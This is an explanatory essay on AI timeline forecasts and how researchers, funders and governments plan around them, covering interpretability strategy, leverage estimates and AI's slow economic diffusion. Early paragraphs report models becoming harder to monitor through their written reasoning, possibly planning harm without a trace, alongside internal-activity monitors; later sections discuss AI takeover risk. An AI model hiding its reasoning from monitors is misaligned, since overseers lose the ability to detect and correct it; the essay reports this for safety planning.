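Lindsey's post describes how one research team began planning for a nearer date. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Anthropic's team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of understanding these mechanisms completely, by breaking a model into parts that people can make sense of and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research into how models think.

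The urgency comes from changes in models that could make it harder to monitor them by reading the reasoning they write before answering, a method developers have relied on heavily. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, a model could plan something harmful without leaving a written trace, and developers would need tools that examine its internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

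The team gave up complete understanding as its main goal, accepting weaker assurance soon instead of stronger assurance that might have taken many years. This choice could matter a great deal if superintelligence comes in 2035. A full account of a model's mechanisms might show that the model has no harmful goals, while a monitor can only catch harmful thoughts that it recognises.

Short timelines were probably not the only reason. A complete account had proved difficult to produce, while attempts to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were going well. A team making slow progress on a distant goal has good reason to change course whatever the forecasts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to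 solving practical problems directly. The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back by several years that month, so the expectation of superintelligence in 2027 can hardly explain DeepMind's decision.

### What happens when the date moves again

Jurkovic's forecasts illustrate the main practical problem with this method. In 2024, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was 2027. In February 2026 it moved to the end of 2029, because Jurkovic had slightly overestimated progress in 2025 and had overestimated its real-world impact by more. In November 2026 it moved back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

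Suppose a researcher had applied the filter each time. In early 2025 they would have dropped any project longer than about three years. In February 2026, with almost four years apparently left, a three-year project would have looked reasonable again. Nine months later that project would still have had more than two years to run, but the deadline would have been about 13 months away, so the researcher would have had to abandon it and start something else. If the median moved to 2030 next spring, the same thing could happen again. Someone who replans after every forecast may never finish anything that takes longer than the gap between two revisions.

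One reply is that the longer forecasts were wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, were among the furthest off, and AI experts also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, but most of what they promised within six months happened within six to 18. This evidence suggests that sticking to the original 2027 date would have done little harm. But Jurkovic's predictions for 2025 had overestimated progress, and nobody knew in February 2026 which error would matter more.

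Short projects suffer least when forecasts change. A team that completed an eleven-week assessment in October 2026 still has the result, whether the next forecast is for 2028 or 2035. Changing forecasts do the most damage to long projects that people abandon halfway. This is some reason to favour short projects even for people who distrust every date, but it also favours quick work over important work, such as building a research field, which nobody can do through a series of unrelated three-month projects.

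People who accept the early dates might also conclude that it is too late to do anything. When a reader of the 2024 post raised this, Jurkovic replied that a near deadline may make each task harder but also makes each additional person's work a larger share of the total effort. The post omitted the AI safety community from its list of important players, on the grounds that outsiders without money or connections would have little influence. Both points can be true, and together they explain why the 2026 advice is to go to the companies.

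Others think that safety researchers already plan too much for early dates. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that these researchers favour plans that help if AGI comes within ten years over plans that help if it takes longer. This is compatible with Jurkovic's complaint, because a five-year plan is short-term by Tsvi's standard but far too slow by Jurkovic's. If both are right, much current work is too slow to help if AGI arrives in 2027 and more hurried than it should be if AGI arrives in 2045.

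### Keeping a fallback

All three kinds of advocacy that Jurkovic recommends aim at a pause or a sharp slowdown, and they may fail. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises campaigners who want companies to stop on their own and safety-minded staff to resign, but who have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them. Alexander's backup is for the more careful companies to use whatever lead they have to do alignment research at the last possible moment, which requires good alignment teams to be in place by then. Jurkovic would also keep some people on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon, and wants companies to become more willing to devote computing power to safety. So the two differ mainly on how much effort should go to the backup.

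If AI companies paused for several years in mid-2027, the deadline would move and a doctorate would again be worth starting. But a pause is valuable largely because people can use the time, and if everyone had dropped their long projects to campaign for one, they would have little ready to work on during it.

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far under 50%, and thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year. Mowshowitz wants more time, having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, but also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the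 expected outcome.

It makes more sense to apply this test to an organisation or a whole field than to each individual, because nobody could start a doctorate if everyone had to pass the first half. Within a group, some people can work on what would help by next autumn while others continue with longer projects as the fallback. Individuals can still arrange their lives so that they are not ruined if the forecast proves too early. A student can take a year's leave from a doctorate instead of quitting, and a campaign group can hold back enough money to keep its staff through 2028.

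## Planning for many possible dates, and how much weight the early ones deserve

Dividing work between next autumn and the 2030s makes sense only if nobody can tell which period will matter more. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that nobody can tell. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, whatever year they consider most likely.

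Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive because most plans need to pay off before then. By Ord's definition, such AI could also take over the world if its goals were wrong. A reader objected that people could argue for years over whether AI had reached that point. Ord replied that with a more precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, forecasters would argue about the last 1%. They would also still have to work out how the date of that milestone related to the deadline for solving alignment.

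### Why the range is so wide

Well-informed people still disagree about the date by decades. A forecaster who is confident in a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Ord points out that when equally capable people disagree, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge their evidence and rules of thumb.

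Individual forecasters also give wide ranges. Before the November revisions, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI that matches top experts ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably. Afterwards, Kokotajlo moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones.

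Ord translated Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms:

| Presidential term | Chance that AI matches top experts in that term |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

An official who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord imagines a smart official who hears all this and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six terms from now. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and a better one than "four years". Most people would take "four years" to mean three to five, and the forecast would invite ridicule if nothing had happened by the end of the fourth year.

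People who warn about the next few years usually mean that AI could transform the world by then, and their critics usually mean that it probably won't. Both claims are right under Ord's distribution, so some of the public disagreement disappears.

### Whether November's evidence narrows it

Ord's figures predate METR's report on Anthropic. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on July 2, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that transformative AI could come within nine months but probably wouldn't. He doubted that AI systems improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion, because progress might level off as the research became more complicated. Nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks, and each time a model masters a benchmark, another gap may appear. Recent gains in mathematics and coding also relied on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can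 attempt a proof repeatedly until it succeeds, but learning to run a profitable café this way would take 100,000 failed attempts with real cafés.

METR found no levelling off at Anthropic, which counts against one of these reasons. The evidence for the reason about checkable tasks is stronger, since METR's later tests found that models were still weak at work that calls for judgement.

Tom Davidson, who also writes for Forethought, moved strongly towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). Davidson reasoned that if the report is right, AI already speeds up research more than expected and its contribution is growing faster than expected, both of which bring full automation closer. Kokotajlo's timelines have also shortened, with a chance of more than 50% now given to an intelligence explosion before 2029. The figure for a similar event in the first row of the table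 was 28%. Ord's best example of a wide personal forecast has therefore become much narrower.

The argument from disagreement has held up better. Erdil puts the same event at around 20%, and Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the charts behind the early dates. Averaging Erdil and Kokotajlo equally gives at least 35%. Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, which is a reason to give more weight to people with earlier dates. But trusting Kokotajlo three times as much as Erdil only raises the average to about 43%, and the reverse lowers it to about 28%. Either way, a planner has to take both the next two years and the years after them seriously.

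All of these figures are higher than Ord's. Ord's 80% range starts three years out, which leaves only a 10% chance of anything sooner. Even Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, now gives the next two years a higher probability than Ord gave the next three. The forecasts may differ partly because they use different milestones. Still, if Ord's method is to respect the spread of expert opinion, applying it to the November 2026 forecasts puts more weight on early dates than Ord did in the summer.

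The revisions also lend Ord some support. Under the AI Futures Project's August model, the speed-up that the team inferred in November was very unlikely. This could be chance, but forecasters whose ranges are too narrow will be surprised more often than they expect, and the next surprise could just as well point to a later date.

### What a five-year project is still worth

Planners can use a probability distribution over arrival dates to estimate how much value a slow project loses. Ord, who used to think there wasn't time to write another book, gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have its effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless in that case and worth its full value otherwise, it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

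The same calculation works for any project and any forecast. The last column of the table compares a slow project with a quick one that is sure to finish in time.

| Chance that AI arrives before the project pays off | Share of value left | How many times better than the quick project it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said that some projects would have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. One possible example is Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that their combined impact has been thousands of times what Ord's would have been alone. Another is AI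 governance, a phrase that was unfamiliar when Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago. Hundreds of specialists now work in the field.

These are success stories, and no one choosing a project today can know whether it will become one. More generally, Ord cautiously guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for transformative AI arriving first. For someone who is 95% sure that AI will transform the world within five years, writing a book would hardly ever be the best option.

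A slow project also has to suit a world that will have changed by the time it is finished. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote the essay. By 2035 different companies might be leading, American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and mass unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that people with long plans should rely less on the politicians and companies now in charge, and be less willing to compromise their principles to please them.

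But the 80% figure is right only if a success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Suppose instead that useful work does twice as much good if AI comes within five years, because so few other people will be ready. Those early cases, with a 20% chance, would then account for a third of the total expected value (0.2 × 2 out of 1.2). A book that missed them would keep two-thirds of its expected value rather than 80%.

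### Greenblatt's case for extra weight on early dates

What doubles in that example is leverage, which means how much good a given effort would do if AI came at a particular date, leaving aside how likely the date is. The two combine in a simple formula:

expected value = probability × leverage

If a project would do three times as much good in a world where AI comes in 2027 as in one where it comes in 2035, its planners should aim for 2027 even if that date is only half as likely.

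Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's essay, agreed with the wide distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. This conclusion depended mostly on leverage and didn't require an early date to be close to certain. At the time, Greenblatt put the odds of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

Early dates deserve extra weight partly because fewer people have prepared for them, so each additional person adds more. Early work is also easier to target, because the companies, officials and technology will be much the same as today's. Someone who wants to reduce risk at a particular company in 2027 can find out how it trains its models, but nobody knows which companies will matter in 2035.

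Greenblatt also thinks the danger is greater if AI comes early, and that most efforts do more good where there is more danger. If the chance of an AI takeover is 2%, work can lower it by at most two percentage points, but if it is 40%, work could lower it by much more. Another reason to give early dates weight is that people probably think better about concrete, nearby problems than about distant ones. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early.

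Another reader doubted that planning for early dates does little harm if they turn out to be wrong. According to this reader, Anthropic and other companies reason that because powerful AI may be coming soon, a careful company should be at the front, which requires building the most advanced systems. If so, acting on an early forecast can help make it come true. The objection applies to building AI far more than to studying its risks or campaigning for a slowdown.

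The argument for giving early dates more weight because they are neglected can also weaken over time. Jurkovic and others now urge people to move to projects that produce results within a year. If many do, the thousandth person to lobby an AI company will add less than the tenth did, and later dates may become the neglected ones. Ord had already noticed many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

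### Forethought's estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, had already discussed several of these arguments in January 2026. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first, progress then becomes very fast, and governments have hardly prepared. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and society has had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

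MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Work on alignment has mainly takeover impact. Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup has mainly trajectory impact.

Greenblatt's reasons mostly concern how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor agree that some people can probably reduce it more if AI comes early, but they point out that the value of doing so depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. If humanity avoids an AI takeover in 2027 and twenty people then seize permanent control of the world, preventing the takeover has achieved much less than it seemed to.

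To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the value of the future depends on getting close to the best possible future. They then estimated the chance of meeting each of four conditions, assuming that AI has not taken over and that the conditions above it in the table are met. Each cell gives Taylor's figure, then MacAskill's.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
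| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything does not happen | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People do not lock in bad values or fail to bargain with one another | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
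| All four (the product) | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

The last row shows the products recalculated from the percentages. They match the note's printed results, apart from rounding, except for Taylor's 2045 figure. The note gives 0.14, but Taylor's four percentages multiply to about 0.157. With this correction, Taylor's 2035 future is worth 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times, and the order of the dates does not change.

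Taylor's reasoning about the first condition shows why the middle date comes out best. In the 2027 case Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, and gives China a 10% chance, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. Together that makes a risk of about 24%:

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24

In Taylor's estimates, slower progress and better preparation cut the American coup risk to 10% by 2035, so the total risk falls even though China's chance of leading rises to 30%. By 2045 China's chance reaches 50%, and the total risk rises again. Someone who considers a Chinese lead less dangerous than Taylor does, or an American lead more dangerous, would put the best date later.

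### Adding the probabilities back

Suppose an effort would lower the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI research became fully automated in 2027, and by 1 point if that happened in 2035. Using Forethought's published figures, the 2035 future is worth 1.29 times the 2027 one for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill (1.31 and 1.56 without rounding). The effort lowers risk 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case, so it does more good in that case by Taylor's values, but slightly more good in the 2035 case by MacAskill's.

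That comparison considers only leverage and treats the dates as equally likely. Their probabilities matter far more than the gap between the two authors. For each of three forecasts, the table below shows how many times more risk an effort would have to remove in the early case for that case to deserve priority. It treats every date in the early period as 2027 and every date in the middle period as 2035. The results are rough because the forecasters' milestones differ somewhat from Forethought's.

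| Forecast | Early period | Middle period | Needed, by Taylor's values | Needed, by MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, mid-2026 | 10% within three years | 40% from then to 2038 | 5.2 times | 6.3 times |
| Kokotajlo, before November | 28% by January 2029 | 48% in the next two presidential terms | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | More than 50% before 2029 | Less than 50% | Less than 1.3 times | Less than 1.6 times |

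The effort in the example removes 1.5 times as much risk in the early case. That is far too little to justify prioritizing it on Ord's forecast, and too little on Kokotajlo's old forecast. On Kokotajlo's new forecast, it is enough by Taylor's values and probably by MacAskill's. So a person could accept every number in Forethought's table and still change plans completely because of what METR found in November.

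Davidson thinks the METR report also makes an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely once AI research is fully automated. This affects leverage as well as probability. A faster explosion raises leverage by making a takeover more likely, so there is more risk to reduce. But it also makes it easier for one company or government to gain an overwhelming lead, which lowers leverage because a future without a takeover is then less valuable.

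The estimates in the table are too uncertain to show which date has more leverage. MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Most of 2035's advantage comes from the last two conditions, about people's values and how well they reflect and bargain. If those two conditions are set equal across the dates, the advantage shrinks from 31% to 4% in Taylor's estimates and from 56% to 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor calls the figures for both conditions guesses, and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last one.

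The two authors' estimates of how good the future is likely to be also differ by a factor of about four, chiefly because MacAskill thinks far fewer people have good enough values. Their agreement on the order of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked together and used the same four conditions. They put numbers on only half of takeover impact. The other half, how much more a given person could reduce the risk in 2027 than in 2035, remains a matter of judgement, and a factor of three there would outweigh everything in the table.

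The estimate does support the narrower claim that the greater danger of early worlds is not enough to show that early work does more good. That conclusion also requires an assumption about what happens to people who survive the danger.

### Why money and labour may suit different dates

MacAskill and Taylor think efforts to reduce the risk of takeover probably have the most leverage if AI comes in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start today should focus on the early end of that range, while funders should focus on the late end, around 2035.

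Money is hard to spend well in a hurry. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will probably be in short supply, and no funder can train a thousand of them in a year. With more time, funders can start organisations and pay for training. If progress is also slower, there may be a long period in which AI can do safety research but remains under human control. Funders could then pay for as many copies of a good AI researcher as their computing budgets allowed.

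Waiting also lets resources grow. The effective altruism movement, which provides much of the money and many of the people for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would have between two and six times as much to work with by 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more by then, so each dollar might achieve less. Waiting also carries a financial risk, because many supporters of AI safety hold their wealth in leading AI companies, and a long wait leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake those companies. A funder who expects to spend in 2035 therefore has good reason to diversify.

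Forethought tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing an AI takeover plan for timelines of ten years or more. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, which is probably less likely on later dates, when people will know more and progress may be slower. On the other hand, today's models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, while a later kind of AI might not. Those who care about the longer future would also lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead from firms they now know well. Greenblatt found the argument about work on the longer future the most persuasive part of the case for later dates, but was unsure how much of the total effort should go to such work.

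### Dividing the dates among people

Ord recommends hedging, which the Forethought essay defines as giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord and Greenblatt mostly agree that work on early dates has more leverage, but disagree about how much more. Ord worries that people who work on AI risk may already be betting on an early date rather than hedging, but admits that nobody knows the full range of their work. One reader thought they were still hedging badly, putting too much into alignment research that may not finish in time and too little into delaying AI. The reader also thought that many who study other problems never ask who would solve those problems if AI came soon.

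Ord has no doubt that governments give far too little weight to AI arriving soon. He compares a minister who responds to disagreement among experts by picking the most convenient date to a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build anything that would divert the lava. It should also start building earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late. The experts may not agree until the ground starts shaking, so waiting for them to agree would be worse than taking either measure alone.

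Ord thinks individuals should specialise, so the people preparing for AI to arrive early need not be the ones working on longer projects. Those who can do something useful immediately should do it, while those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to reach a senior post over ten years, should not give it up merely because AI might arrive first. Someone who spends four years on a treaty proposal may feel foolish if AI then overtakes it, but Ord argues that this would not mean they were wrong to start.

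Specialising in different dates works only if somebody tracks how many people are preparing for each one. The first few people to prepare for a given date can pick the best projects, and later arrivals get what remains, so each additional person achieves less. If everyone switches to 2027 after reading a new forecast, nobody is left working on 2035, even though each person's choice may be sensible. Large funders are best placed to notice this, because they could ask each applicant when the project would start to have an effect and tally the answers.

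## The case that adoption, more than invention, sets the pace

Toby Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about when AI will reach a given level of ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this date matters less than most forecasters suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI could improve very fast and still take decades to transform the economy, because people, firms and laws change slowly. The essay happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers often treat the two as opposite ends of a spectrum. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they still expect it to redefine much of what people do at work.

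### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from an older theory of how innovations spread. Their account has four stages, each with its own obstacles. The examples in the table come from slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Scarce hardware, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
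| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance outside the laboratory |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology | Extreme personalisation of software | Regulation, and changes that many people have to make together |

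Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, covers early adoption and adaptation.

A high test score is weak evidence that a model will make a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law more than the practical skills lawyers need. Good lawyers can disagree about the right strategy for a court filing, so nobody can grade one against an answer sheet. Learning from real use also takes time. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by repetition, with better software allowing more driving and more driving producing better data, but this took over two decades because every round had to be safe enough for public roads.

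The delays are longest where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 examples of machine learning being used to predict people's futures, such as whether they will commit a crime, and make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the medical software company Epic illustrates one reason for caution. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

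People also change their habits slowly even when little can go wrong. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. This is a gain of about 25% for each hour of use, so the total was small mainly because people used AI so little.

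Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore distinguish deployment from diffusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant release probably speeds up diffusion slightly. They think diffusion feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide whether to try each new use for AI they hear about.

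Electricity is this argument's main example of slow adaptation. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that American manufacturing began to electrify in the 1890s, that electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and that the change was not complete until the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their plants around the production line, which also changed how they hired and trained workers. The benefits showed up in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. On the same schedule, the benefits of AI would show up in the early 2060s, counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022. AI could well be faster, since it reaches most users over connections they already have, but those connections don't speed up organizational changes such as redesigning a hospital.

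### The November 2026 position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on November 10, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to 2027. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

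Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. The first takes AI's power seriously but overlooks the obstacles to using it, and includes company heads who promise a century of progress within a few years. They also put some of the industry's strongest critics in this group, because those critics see slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. The second group understands the obstacles well but wants to preserve existing professions and rules, even if that means resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

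Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain what they would do differently. Even if AI discovers promising drugs much faster, patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. Enthusiasts forget about the trials, and defenders of the status quo bring them up as if that settled the matter. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster, including what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators would have to change.

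They take a short-term view of deployment and a long-term view of institutions. They want regulators to handle deployment sector by sector and respond to what happens. The 2025 essay takes the regulation of self-driving cars as its model. American officials collected evidence, set standards and kept the power to revoke licences, none of which required a forecast of superintelligence. Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

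Reforming an institution takes much longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. Rebuilding the system for testing drugs could easily take a decade, so it would be excluded by Jurkovic's filter for projects that produce benefits within a year.

Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks. The 2025 guide describes resilience as the ability to adapt to effects that nobody foresaw, and offers it as an alternative to predicting and preventing every harm. As evidence, the guide cites Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published predictions for the years to 2026. The technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. So a planner with an excellent technical forecast may still prepare for the wrong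 social problem.

When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures. That is reasonable for a scholar, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide now how many power stations it will need in 2040. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on where the two groups agree. They thought common ground on policy mattered more than agreement in beliefs.

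### Five- to ten-year problems

Dan Wang, a Stanford-based writer on Chinese technology, complains in an annual essay, *2025 letter*, that talk about AI makes thinking "obsessively short term". People lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they assume superintelligence will have changed everything by then. At one San Francisco party, somebody told Wang not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it. Wang heard the same about climate change at another party.

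Wang traces this attitude to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world. Governments that believe such a lead is within reach have reason to put almost everything into gaining it first. Wang thinks this helps explain why the United States limited chip sales to China in 2022. If the contest will be over in a few years, it barely matters that the limits push Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

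Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account, in which the ideas of short timelines, sudden takeoffs and decisive advantage became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release. But the government announced the first major limits in October 2022, almost two months before that release. So the ideas may better explain why officials kept the policy than why they adopted it.

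Wang wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and work out how companies and workers will use AI, though he is not sceptical about the technology itself. In 2000 China could generate a third as much electricity as the United States, and by 2024 it could generate more than two and a half times as much. Chinese companies have also concentrated on putting AI into robots and production lines. Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than an AI race, because a race implies a finish line. Building power stations would make sense even to someone who expects superintelligence soon, because data centres need a great deal of electricity.

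Some American investment figures fit Wang's worry. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. But the cause may be the AI boom itself rather than short-term thinking. Furman points out that the boom adds demand to an economy already at full employment, which raises interest rates and makes other investment more expensive. Construction of power facilities, including oil and gas, was the main exception, rising by 6%, probably in part to supply data centres.

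### What had reached the economy by late 2026

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. About 18% of American firms used it at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. Around the same time, central banks and university researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of the businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Stanford figure of 78% for 2024. These figures could all be accurate, because a firm can truthfully say it uses AI whether it has rebuilt its operations around the technology or just has a few employees who consult a chatbot.

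Wells also reports that 55% of people in the United States used AI by August 2025, and that AI had spread faster than personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned such comparisons in their essay. Computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and user counts don't show how many hours people spend using the technology.

Studies of how heavily firms use AI are more consistent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, found that use was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured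 gains were smaller than they perceived. Those gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

So far, AI has affected the economy most clearly through companies' spending on building it. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Yet Furman estimates that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and counted only spending above the earlier trend, which came to 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that excess went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

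These figures leave out anything AI does for the people who use it, so the country would have got the same boost if nobody had used the machines. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman had told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI may have added roughly half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, compared with about seven years at 10%.

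Furman thinks most firms have not yet used AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10% have found large gains. Some firms have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, and that work has not yet produced results. Economists call a dip in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve. If AI follows this pattern, poor figures today are compatible with large gains later, which makes Furman's optimism hard to test.

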